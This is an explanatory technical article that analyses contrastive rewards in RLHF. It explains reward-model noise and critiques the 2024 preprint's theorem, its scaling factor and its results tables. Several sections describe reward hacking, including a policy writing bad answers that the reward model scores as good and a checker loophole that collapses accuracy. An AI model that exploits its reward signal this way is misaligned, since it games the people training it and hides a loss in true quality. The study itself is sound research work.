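# Contrastive rewards in RLHF: subtracting baseline scores to counter reward-model noise

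## The problem of noisy reward models and the procedure proposed in 2024

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model stands in for human judges, and its scores contain errors. In March 2024, Wei Shen, Xiaoying Zhang, Yuanshun Yao, Rui Zheng, Hongyi Guo and Yang Liu proposed contrastive rewards, a small change to the training signal meant to make training less sensitive to those errors. The method scores each new answer relative to the answers that the model gave to the same prompt before reinforcement learning began.

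### How RLHF works

The 2024 proposal keeps the outline that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that people have written to prompts. The resulting model is called the SFT model.

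Next, the SFT model produces several answers to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. The reward model learns from these comparisons to assign a single number to any pair of prompt and answer. In the last stage, a copy of the SFT model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

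The reward model's training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the preferences people express reflect those strengths imperfectly, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

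σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. If y⁺ is the answer that the judge preferred and y⁻ the one that lost, training minimises the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Once the reward model is ready, its parameters stay fixed and the policy trains against it. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives to an answer and π₀(y|x) the probability that the SFT model gives to the same answer. The policy maximises the average of

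r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, averages β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

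The usual algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. An answer becomes more likely if its reward exceeds the critic's prediction and less likely if it falls short. Shen and colleagues set β to 0.05 and PPO's clipping range to 0.2, so raising an answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value does not improve the training objective.

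### Three kinds of error in the scores

A reward-model score is roughly the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset shared by all answers to the prompt, a bonus for some feature of the answer such as its length, and a random error. The last three are unwanted, and they behave very differently under training.

Random errors come largely from the labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) that preference datasets contain both wrong and ambiguous pairs, and that the preference is weak in most pairs. Shen also co-authored that paper, which appeared two months before the contrastive-reward proposal.

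More recent estimates of the error rate vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6% of UltraFeedback and 39% of HH-RLHF, one of the datasets on which Shen and colleagues trained. The 39% may overstate the error rate. HH-RLHF records which of two answers a person preferred, but Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separately rated item, so some of the flags may mark close calls rather than mistakes. The rate also varies within a dataset. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that clear instructions produce consistent labels, so a single noise rate for all samples is a poor assumption.

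In their theorem, Shen and colleagues describe reward-model noise with two probabilities: c₀, the chance that the model scores a bad answer as good, and c₁, the chance that it scores a good answer as bad.

The shared offset instead arises because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to both changes nothing. Scores of 3.0 and 2.0 imply a 73% preference, and so do scores of 103 and 102. The constant can also differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had this problem when they combined several reward models by taking the minimum or median of their scores. Those statistics are meaningless if each model has its own constant for each prompt, so they added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Ouyang and colleagues had only shifted all scores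 by one number so that human-written answers averaged zero, which left the differences between prompts unchanged.

Reward offsets between prompts can affect PPO training, although in theory they should not matter. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. However, PPO works with finite batches that mix many prompts, and its critic must learn each prompt's usual reward level. Until it does, a mediocre answer to a high-scoring prompt can look better than a very good answer to a low-scoring one.

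The offsets are large. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings. Not all of this variance is error, however. On the older HelpSteer set, 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts. There, they subtracted from each score the mean score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts. Subtraction left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but made the selected answers 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful on a scale from 0 to 4. They were selecting data, not training a policy, so the loss may not carry over to RLHF, but it shows that a prompt's average score can contain real information, which subtraction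 discards.

The third error is a bias towards some feature of the answer. The standard example is length. Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the known limitations of Bradley–Terry training. The policy can exploit this bias on every prompt by writing more, whereas it can't exploit an offset, because every answer to the prompt gets the same one.

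### Overoptimization

Exploiting reward-model errors in this way is called reward hacking. It leads to overoptimization, where further training keeps raising the reward-model score while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell.

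The fall in true quality helps identify which errors cause it. Gao and colleagues analysed the case where the score is true quality plus independent noise, with quality normally distributed and the noise either normal or tightly bounded. Optimisation would then partly select responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. A decline requires noise with a different distribution or a systematic error. A remedy for random mislabelling might therefore work as intended and still leave the worst of the problem in place.

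Systematic errors also grow during training, because the reward model was trained on answers from the SFT model and the policy's answers resemble those less and less. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a consequence of this shift and shows that even unlimited preference data from the SFT model may not fix it.

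More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the number of comparisons would therefore justify only about 0.7 more nats of KL divergence.

The KL penalty is the usual defence, but it may be a weak one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted much like early stopping. The policy stopped changing sooner, but its gold score at any given distance from the SFT model was no better. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

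### The procedure

Shen and colleagues propose their alternative in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, a preprint they posted on arXiv on 12 March 2024 and revised two days later. The work was an internship project at ByteDance Research.

The method leaves the reward model alone and changes what PPO receives from it:

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, the SFT model answers every training prompt k times. These are the baseline answers.
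2. The reward model scores the baseline answers, and the trainer stores their mean for each prompt.
3. During training the policy writes a new answer y to prompt x, and the reward model scores it as usual.
4. The trainer subtracts the stored mean for that prompt. The result is the contrastive reward.
5. The trainer multiplies the contrastive reward by a factor λ and passes it to PPO, which runs with its critic and KL penalty as before.

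In symbols, with b₁, …, b_k for the baseline answers,

contrastive reward = r(x, y) − [ r(x, b₁) + … + r(x, b_k) ] / k.

An answer earns a positive reward only if it scores higher than the SFT model's average answer to the same prompt. Any offset C(x) that depends only on the prompt appears in both scores and cancels, but a length bonus does not cancel if the new answer is longer than the baseline answers.

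The rescaling in step 5 has a practical history. PPO implementations commonly divide rewards by a running standard deviation to keep them on a steady scale. Shen and colleagues noticed that in their runs this standard deviation kept growing, so the rewards shrank as training went on and the policy learned less and less. They got better results without the division. That left another difficulty, because contrastive rewards are usually much smaller than raw scores, and feeding smaller rewards to PPO has about the same effect as lowering the learning rate. They therefore scaled the contrastive rewards back up to the size of the raw ones:

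λ = running mean of raw rewards / running mean of contrastive rewards.

Suppose the five baseline answers to prompt A score 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8, with a mean of 2.0, and the policy's new answer scores 3.0. For prompt B, the baseline mean is 6.0 and the new answer scores 6.5. Subtracting the baseline means gives contrastive rewards of 1.0 and 0.5. If the running averages covered only these two answers, the raw mean would be 4.75, the contrastive mean would be 0.75, and λ would be 4.75 / 0.75 ≈ 6.33.

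| | Raw score | Baseline mean | Contrastive reward | Final reward (× 6.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.33 |
| Prompt B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 3.17 |

The answer to B scores more than twice as high as the answer to A on raw reward, but after the subtraction it gets half as much, because the answer to A improved more on what the SFT model could already do. The average reward is still 4.75.

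Prompt A also shows why one baseline answer is not enough. With k = 1, the baseline could have been any of the five scores, so the contrastive reward could have ranged from 0.6 to 1.4. Averaging the scores of five answers reduces the baseline's standard error to about 0.14.

The factor λ is the least satisfactory part of the design. Suppose the reward model gave every answer 10 more points, which would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The contrastive rewards would stay at 1.0 and 0.5, but λ would rise to 14.75 / 0.75, or about 19.7. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant, but λ brings it back as a multiplier, which also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

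In the first training steps, λ can also become very large or negative. The policy is still almost identical to the SFT model, so the mean contrastive reward, which is the denominator of λ, should be close to zero and may be positive or negative. An implementation would need a lower limit on the denominator or a warm-up period, and the published formula has neither.

The procedure adds a modest amount of computation, almost all of it before training, when k extra answers per prompt are generated and scored. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, so k = 5 would mean 155,000 additional answers for a set of that size. During training, the trainer looks up one stored number per prompt and subtracts it. The prompts must be known in advance, and the baseline stays fixed as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues suggested a second round of training with baseline answers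 from the improved policy, which would require repeating the sampling.

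## What the mathematics shows about subtracting a baseline

Shen and colleagues support their procedure with a theorem about noisy scores and infer five benefits from it, but the theorem is false as stated. A correct version is short and gives the contrastive reward no advantage over the raw reward, because random errors shrink both signals by the same factor. Subtracting a baseline can, however, reduce the variance of the updates.

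### Theorem 3.1 and the five benefits

The theorem assumes a simplified setting in which each answer is either good or bad and the reward model gives it a score r of 1 or 0. The correct score r* is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The error rates c₀ (bad answers scored 1) and c₁ (good answers scored 0) may differ between prompts. The theorem uses the score r_b of a single baseline answer in place of the average score of k baseline answers.

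Theorem 3.1 assumes that r and r_b are independent given r*, the true quality of the new answer. It then states that for any prompt

E[r − r_b] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · Pr(r ≠ r_b) · (2 Pr(r* = 1) − 1).

Shen and colleagues interpret each factor in the formula. The first shrinks when the reward model errs often on a prompt, so uncertain prompts should influence training less. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, this factor is constant and does not affect which policy is best. They count this as robustness. The middle factor should encourage answers that differ from the baseline, and the last should reduce the weight of difficult prompts, where good answers are rare. They also expect lower variance, partly because the contrastive reward resembles the baselines long used in reinforcement learning and partly because the factors scale the reward down.

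### A counterexample

With a reward model that never errs (c₀ = c₁ = 0), a policy that answers a prompt correctly half the time has an average score of 0.5. An independent baseline answer that is correct 20% of the time has an average score of 0.2, so the expected contrastive reward is 0.3.

In the formula, the first factor is 1. The two scores differ when only the new answer is correct (probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4) or only the baseline answer is (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), so the middle factor is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The last factor is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the product is 0. The theorem's assumption holds here because a perfect score cannot vary once r* is fixed, which makes it independent of the baseline's score.

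The formula can even get the sign wrong. If the policy is correct 40% of the time against the same baseline, the true expectation is +0.2, but the formula gives 0.44 × (−0.2) = −0.088. It also fails at the first step of training, when the policy is still the SFT model, so the expected contrastive reward must be zero. For a prompt with a 70% success rate, the formula gives 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.168.

These are not rare exceptions. Write p for the policy's success rate and q for the baseline's. With a perfect reward model and independent answers, the formula is correct only if

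(p + q − 2pq)(2p − 1) = p − q, which simplifies to 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) = 0.

So either the baseline is correct exactly half the time, or the policy is always right or always wrong.

The error is in Appendix A of the preprint. The proof splits the baseline's average score into the cases where the two scores agree and where they differ. It treats the new answer's score as independent of whether the scores agree, and gives good and bad new answers the same chance of agreeing with the baseline. Neither step follows from the stated assumption. In the counterexample, a good new answer agrees with the baseline 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, but the proof uses 50% for both.

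There is also a slip in the symbols. The probability that a good answer scores 0 is c₁ by definition, but the proof writes c₀, and it makes the matching substitution for bad answers. With the right symbols, and still granting the faulty independence steps, the result would be

Pr(r ≠ r_b) · [ (1 − c₀ − c₁)(2 Pr(r* = 1) − 1) + c₀ − c₁ ].

The robustness argument depends on the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, which then multiplies the whole expression only if the two error rates are equal.

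### The formula that holds

A better assumption is that each score errs according to the quality of its own answer. A new answer scores 1 if it is good and the reward model recognises it, or if it is bad and the reward model makes a mistake:

E[r] = p(1 − c₁) + (1 − p)c₀ = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p.

The same calculation for the baseline answer gives E[r_b] = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)q. Subtracting removes c₀:

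E[r − r_b] = (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − q).

The expected contrastive reward is the true difference in quality times a noise factor. With c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the average scores are 0.59 and 0.45. Their difference is 0.14, which equals 0.7 × 0.2. (The original formula gives 0.1425 here if the scores are independent. It comes close only because the reward model scores the baseline 1 nearly half the time.)

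The noise factor is no achievement of the subtraction. For any particular answer y, the expected raw score is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)r*(y). The first term is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy:

gradient of average raw reward = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × gradient of average true reward.

Ordinary RLHF therefore already gives less weight to prompts with noisy scores. If the noise rates are the same for all prompts, noise does not change the best policy for the raw reward either. With a KL penalty, noise can change the best policy, because it shrinks the reward but not the penalty. Multiplying the reward by 0.7 has the same effect as raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.05 to about 0.071.

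The correct formula does not support two of the claimed benefits. It contains neither a factor that favours answers for being different nor the factor 2 Pr(r* = 1) − 1, which was said to reduce the weight of hard prompts. The second factor would have been a strange way to do so, because it is negative when the success rate is below 50% and its magnitude is larger at a success rate of 10% (0.8) than at 60% (0.2).

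Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that ordinary training can tolerate a lot of random noise. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of training on automatically checked answers, mostly in mathematics and code. In one, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a noise factor of only 0.2. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, which the noise factor alone would not predict.

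The corrected formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for the policy's answers and the baseline answers. Reward hacking breaks that assumption. Suppose the policy's true success rate stays at the baseline's 0.5, but it learns to write bad answers that the reward model rates as good, so that c₀ for its answers rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Its average score becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and its expected contrastive reward is 0.15, slightly more than the 0.14 for a real improvement from 0.5 to 0.7.

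Errors of this kind do much more damage than random ones. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Learned reward models may not have such a clear-cut loophole, but a policy that finds one gains from it under either reward.

### Noisy labels and corrected gradients

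The factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ comes from research on learning from mislabelled data, which Shen and colleagues name as their inspiration. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to correct a training loss for known error rates so that its average equals the loss on clean labels. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, carried the idea over to rewards. For scores of 0 and 1, the corrected reward is

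(r − c₀) / (1 − c₀ − c₁).

With c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2, a score of 1 becomes 1.286 and a score of 0 becomes −0.143. A good answer then receives 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a bad one receives 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. This correction increases the variance, which can grow without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1.

Yang Liu and Hongyi Guo, who later co-authored the contrastive-reward preprint, wanted to avoid estimating error rates. In *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), they train a classifier on its ordinary loss minus a second loss, which compares its prediction for one random example with the label of another. Noise multiplies the expected value of this difference by 1 − c₀ − c₁, so the best classifier stays the same. Subtracting the second loss changes what the classifier learns, because that loss depends on the classifier and discourages it from predicting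 the common label regardless of the input. In contrastive rewards, the baseline score does not depend on the policy being trained.

The closest earlier method, from *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020), has the same limitation. It subtracts a randomly drawn reward from each observed one. Lemma 1 in the paper is essentially the correct formula above. On average, the result is the true reward times the noise factor, plus a constant. Wang, Guo and colleagues also note that the uncorrected noisy reward has the same form with a different constant. They justify the subtraction by arguing that its constant stays moderate when noise is high, and they accept that drawing a random reward each time adds variance.

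More recently, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) returned to explicit correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers per prompt during training and compares each answer's score with the group's mean. They proved that noise multiplies the gradient by 1 − c₀ − c₁ in Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not remove this factor, so they divide it out using estimated error rates.

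They tested the correction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the error rates of the worked example:

| Model | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |

The second model did better with corrected noise than with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but variation between runs could also explain the result. They also tested real reward models, converting the continuous scores to 0 or 1, and the gains on GSM8K were 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points.

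For Dr. GRPO with one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction amounts to multiplying every mean-centred reward by the same number, 1.43 in this example. Raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty would have the same effect. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this factor, so El Mansouri and colleagues also had to estimate the standard deviation without noise.

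The contrastive reward method doesn't estimate c₀ or c₁, so it cannot make this correction. Even explicit corrections work only in a narrow range of cases. Gupta and Joshi report that a related method failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. They found no test of either method against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

### Why a constant per prompt is neutral

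The argument so far used scores of 0 and 1, but the main conclusion holds for any scores. Subtracting a prompt's stored baseline mean, C, leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The average contrastive reward for a prompt is the sum over all answers y of π(y|x)[r(x, y) − C]. Its gradient is

Σ ∇π(y|x) r(x, y) − C · ∇Σ π(y|x).

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the second term vanishes. This holds even if five unrepresentative baseline answers make C too high or too low, so errors in C do not bias the expected update.

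The KL penalty does not change the conclusion. Rafailov and colleagues' result that prompt-level constants do not affect the optimal policy follows from a short rearrangement. Let

π̂(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the SFT model and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective for a prompt, average contrastive reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, then equals

β log Z − C − β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

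Only the last term depends on the policy. It reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π̂, whatever the value of C. For example, if the SFT model is equally likely to give two answers that score 3 and 2, and β = 1, the best policy chooses the higher-scoring one with probability e³/(e³ + e²) = 73%. Subtracting 2 from both scores gives e/(e + 1), which is also 73%.

The proof requires undiscounted returns, meaning that a reward at the end of an answer counts fully for every token before it. With a discount factor γ below 1, the constant's effect depends on the answer's length. At γ = 0.95, the first token of a 20-token answer receives 38% of the final reward, while the first token of a 100-token answer receives 0.6%. Subtracting a positive constant would therefore penalise short answers more than long ones. The values Shen and colleagues list, read literally, set γ to 0.95 and another PPO parameter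 to 1. They may have swapped the two, since RLHF usually leaves returns undiscounted.

### What subtraction can change

Subtracting a good baseline can reduce the noise in the gradient estimates used for training. In a simple example, a prompt has two equally likely answers that score 6.5 and 5.5, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the first answer. The gradient estimate is 0.5 times the score when the first answer is sampled and −0.5 times the score when the second is sampled. With the raw scores, the estimates are 3.25 and −2.75, which average 0.25. Subtracting 6 from each score makes both estimates exactly 0.25, which removes the variance and leaves the expected update unchanged.

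PPO's critic already subtracts much of each prompt's usual score, and if it predicted that score accurately, subtracting a stored baseline would be redundant. The less accurate the critic's predictions, the more the stored baseline helps. The benefit could be large, because much of the score variance in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's reward models lay between prompts. However, Shen and colleagues initialise the critic from the reward model, so it may start with fair estimates of the raw scores and have to unlearn them once the rewards are relative.

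The other argument for lower variance, that the factors in Theorem 3.1 make the reward smaller, is weak. Shrinking a reward shrinks the useful signal along with the noise, and λ then scales the reward back up.

Even a small length bonus can have a large effect. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 points to the longer of two equally good answers. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. Subtracting the baseline mean does not change this factor.

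### The scaling factor λ

The neutrality result applies to the subtraction but not to λ, which multiplies the contrastive reward. If the KL term stays unscaled, as the published objective suggests, multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by λ. In the two-prompt example from the description of the procedure, λ was 6.33, which reduces β from 0.05 to an effective 0.008. The odds of the longer answer then rise by a factor of exp(0.1/0.008), or roughly 300,000. Training would stop long before the policy reached that optimum, but the incentive to favor the longer answer is much stronger than without λ.

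Let B be the average score of the baseline answers and m the policy's average improvement over it. Ignoring the lag in the running means, λ = (B + m)/m = 1 + B/m. With B = 4, as in the example:

| Average improvement m | λ | Effective β |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −79 | reward reversed |
| 0.05 | 81 | 0.0006 |
| 0.20 | 21 | 0.0024 |
| 0.75 | 6.33 | 0.008 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 0.010 |

The KL penalty is therefore weakest at the start of training and grows stronger as the policy improves. If scores for the same prompt vary by about 0.3 points, m for a first batch of 64 answers would typically be about 0.04 above or below zero by chance. A negative m makes λ negative, so PPO would reward the answers that the reward model scores lowest. This would lower m further and keep λ negative.

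The same can happen later in training, depending on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If baseline scores average zero, λ is 1 and the KL penalty keeps its nominal strength. If they average −2, λ is negative for every improvement between 0 and 2 points, and training would push the policy back towards the SFT model's level. Shen and colleagues report successful runs, so their code presumably avoided this problem, but they do not describe how. Without that detail, an improvement over ordinary PPO could come from a weaker KL penalty as easily as from the baseline.

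## What the paper's own experiments found

Shen and colleagues compared policies trained with contrastive rewards against ordinary PPO policies. The contrastive-reward policies did better in every main comparison, by about 20% in human evaluation according to their summary. The improvement is clear on summarization and smaller or less certain elsewhere. None of the experiments tests whether the improvement comes from handling reward-model noise better.

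### Models, data and judges

In the main experiments, the policies and reward models all started from Llama 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. The training data came from three public sets of human preferences:

- Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 conversations with AI assistants, some testing helpfulness and others harmlessness. Shen and colleagues mixed the two kinds for training but judged them separately.
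- OpenAI's summarization set has 117,000 training examples, each a Reddit post with two summaries.
- The PKU safety set, from Peking University, has 297,000 comparisons. Shen and colleagues dropped those in which the preferred answer was unsafe, which left 95,000 for training.

The experiments compared each contrastive policy, which used k = 5 baseline answers, with the SFT model, a PPO policy and a policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

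GPT-4 compared the answers to each prompt twice, with their order swapped the second time. If it declared a tie or its verdict changed after the swap, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. Shen and colleagues say they judged 100 prompts each for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization. They give no number for PKU, but its percentages are consistent with a sample of 300.

The paper also used two public reward models, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, to pick the better answer on larger samples of 500 prompts each for HH-RLHF and PKU, and 200 for summarization.

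### Margins over PPO

The margin is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. With samples this small, some of it could be luck in the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. If a win counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, it becomes

standard error = √( [ w + l − (w − l)² ] / n ),

where w and l are the shares of wins and losses and n is the number of prompts. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For harmlessness, w = 0.324 and l = 0.147, so the standard error is about 6.6 points and the interval is 17.7 ± 13.0.

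| Task | Win / tie / loss (%) | Margin, GPT-4 with people | Margin, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 17.7 ± 13.0 | 11.0 ± 10.9 |
| Helpfulness | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 23.0 ± 18.4 | 9.8 ± 10.8 |
| Summarization | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 28.0 ± 17.8 | 27.0 ± 13.0 |
| PKU safety | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 6.1 ± 9.3 | 7.1 ± 7.3 |

When people break the ties, three of the four margins, all except PKU's, exceed the sampling error. When GPT-4 judges alone, only the summarization margin does.

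Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of a single model's accuracy and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. These intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a favorable random seed could account for some of the lead.

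People judged only the pairs that GPT-4 couldn't separate, and they leaned towards the contrastive policy only on HH-RLHF. On summarization, GPT-4 alone gave the policy 39 wins and 12 losses, and people added 20 wins and 19 losses. On PKU, they added 12 points of wins and 13 of losses. An even split isn't surprising for such pairs, but it means that GPT-4 supplied nearly all of the largest margin in what the paper presents as human evaluation.

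The contrastive policy beat DPO by 11.8 points on harmlessness, 58.8 on helpfulness, 23.0 on summarization and 2.3 on PKU. The helpfulness margin is suspiciously large, because the policy beat the SFT model by only 45.1 points on the same task. This suggests that DPO training had made the model worse. A better-tuned DPO policy would have been harder to beat.

### Errors in the results tables

The helpfulness margin of 23.0 over PPO is probably wrong. The main table gives the same three figures, 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0, for helpfulness against PPO and for summarization against DPO. A second table, which varies the number of baseline answers, gives 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 for helpfulness against PPO, a margin of 18.5.

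The second version, with 48.0, 22.5 and 29.5, looks correct. To within rounding, these percentages correspond to 49, 23 and 30 prompts out of 102, and all the other human-assisted percentages for HH-RLHF also correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 102. The figures 58.0, 7.0 and 35.0 don't fit 102 prompts but do fit the 100 summarization prompts, so someone probably copied the summarization result into the wrong cell. The corrected margin, 18.5 ± 16.9, only just exceeds the sampling error.

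Two rows also add up to more than 100%. GPT-4's verdicts on harmlessness against the SFT model sum to 103.9%, and the summarization result against PPO sums to 103%. If the misprint in the summarization result is in the ties, the margin is still 28 points. If it is in the wins, the margin is 25, and if it is in the losses, the margin is 31. All three margins are well above the sampling error.

On summarization, GPT-4 gave the contrastive policy 61 wins, 36 ties and 3 losses against the SFT model. With people breaking ties, the result was 61 wins, 7 ties and 32 losses. The counts add up only if people settled 29 ties and chose the SFT model every time, which is hard to believe.

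The main text and appendix also differ on how long the reward models were trained. The main text says up to three epochs (passes through the data), while the appendix says one.

### Two reward models as judges

UltraRM and PairRM give similar results on summarization but very different results on everything else. The table shows the contrastive policy's win rate over PPO, with 95% sampling error. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

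| Dataset | Prompts | UltraRM | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 54.4% ± 4.4 | 77.2% ± 3.7 |
| Summarization | 200 | 74.0% ± 6.1 | 75.5% ± 6.0 |
| PKU safety | 500 | 51.8% ± 4.4 | 76.3% ± 3.7 |

By UltraRM's scores, the PKU result is indistinguishable from chance and the HH-RLHF result is borderline given the sampling error. The average scores are broadly consistent with this. On HH-RLHF, the average was 6.325 for the SFT model, 8.204 for PPO and 8.248 for the contrastive policy, so contrastive rewards added about 2% to PPO's gain. They added 15% on PKU and 66% on summarization, where PPO had gained little.

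On all three datasets, PairRM rated the contrastive policy above PPO more often (76–77% of the time) than above the SFT model (71–72%), which, if taken at face value, would mean that PPO training made the answers worse. UltraRM's averages suggest the opposite, as do the human-assisted results on HH-RLHF and PKU, where the contrastive policy did better against the SFT model than against PPO.

UltraRM and PairRM are both poor at judging safety. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested how often reward models prefer the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50%. UltraRM scored 96.4% on ordinary chat and PairRM 90.2%, but on safety they scored 56.0% and 40.1%. When the right response to a dangerous request was to refuse, UltraRM preferred the refusal only 18% of the time. Their scores on PKU and on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF are therefore weak evidence, and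 averaging the two models' scores would not help.

UltraRM and PairRM aren't independent judges on the other tasks either. Shen and colleagues justify using them by saying that both models trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated answers, and that UltraFeedback includes most of their three datasets. But *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists six sources for its prompts, and none of the three datasets is among them. The overlap comes from the models' other training data. Cui and colleagues added OpenAI's summarization data and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF when they trained UltraRM. PairRM's download page, Hugging Face's *PairRM* (2023), lists HH-RLHF and the summarization data among its training sets.

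This matters because the reward models used to train the policies learned from the same human labels. If those labels favour some superficial feature, the training reward model and both judges may all have learned to reward it, and a policy that exploits it would score higher with all three. UltraRM agreed with human preferences on 74.0% of summarization pairs and 71.0% of helpfulness pairs, which leaves many errors that the models could share.

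Testing more prompts would have avoided much of the sampling error. Running a reward model takes little compute, and the validation sets held between 8,550 and 13,000 examples. Even 4,000 prompts would have cut the error to about 1.5 points. Averaging scores over several answers per prompt also helps. For a coding test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at 4 points without this averaging and 1 or 2 points with it.

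### One, three or five baseline answers

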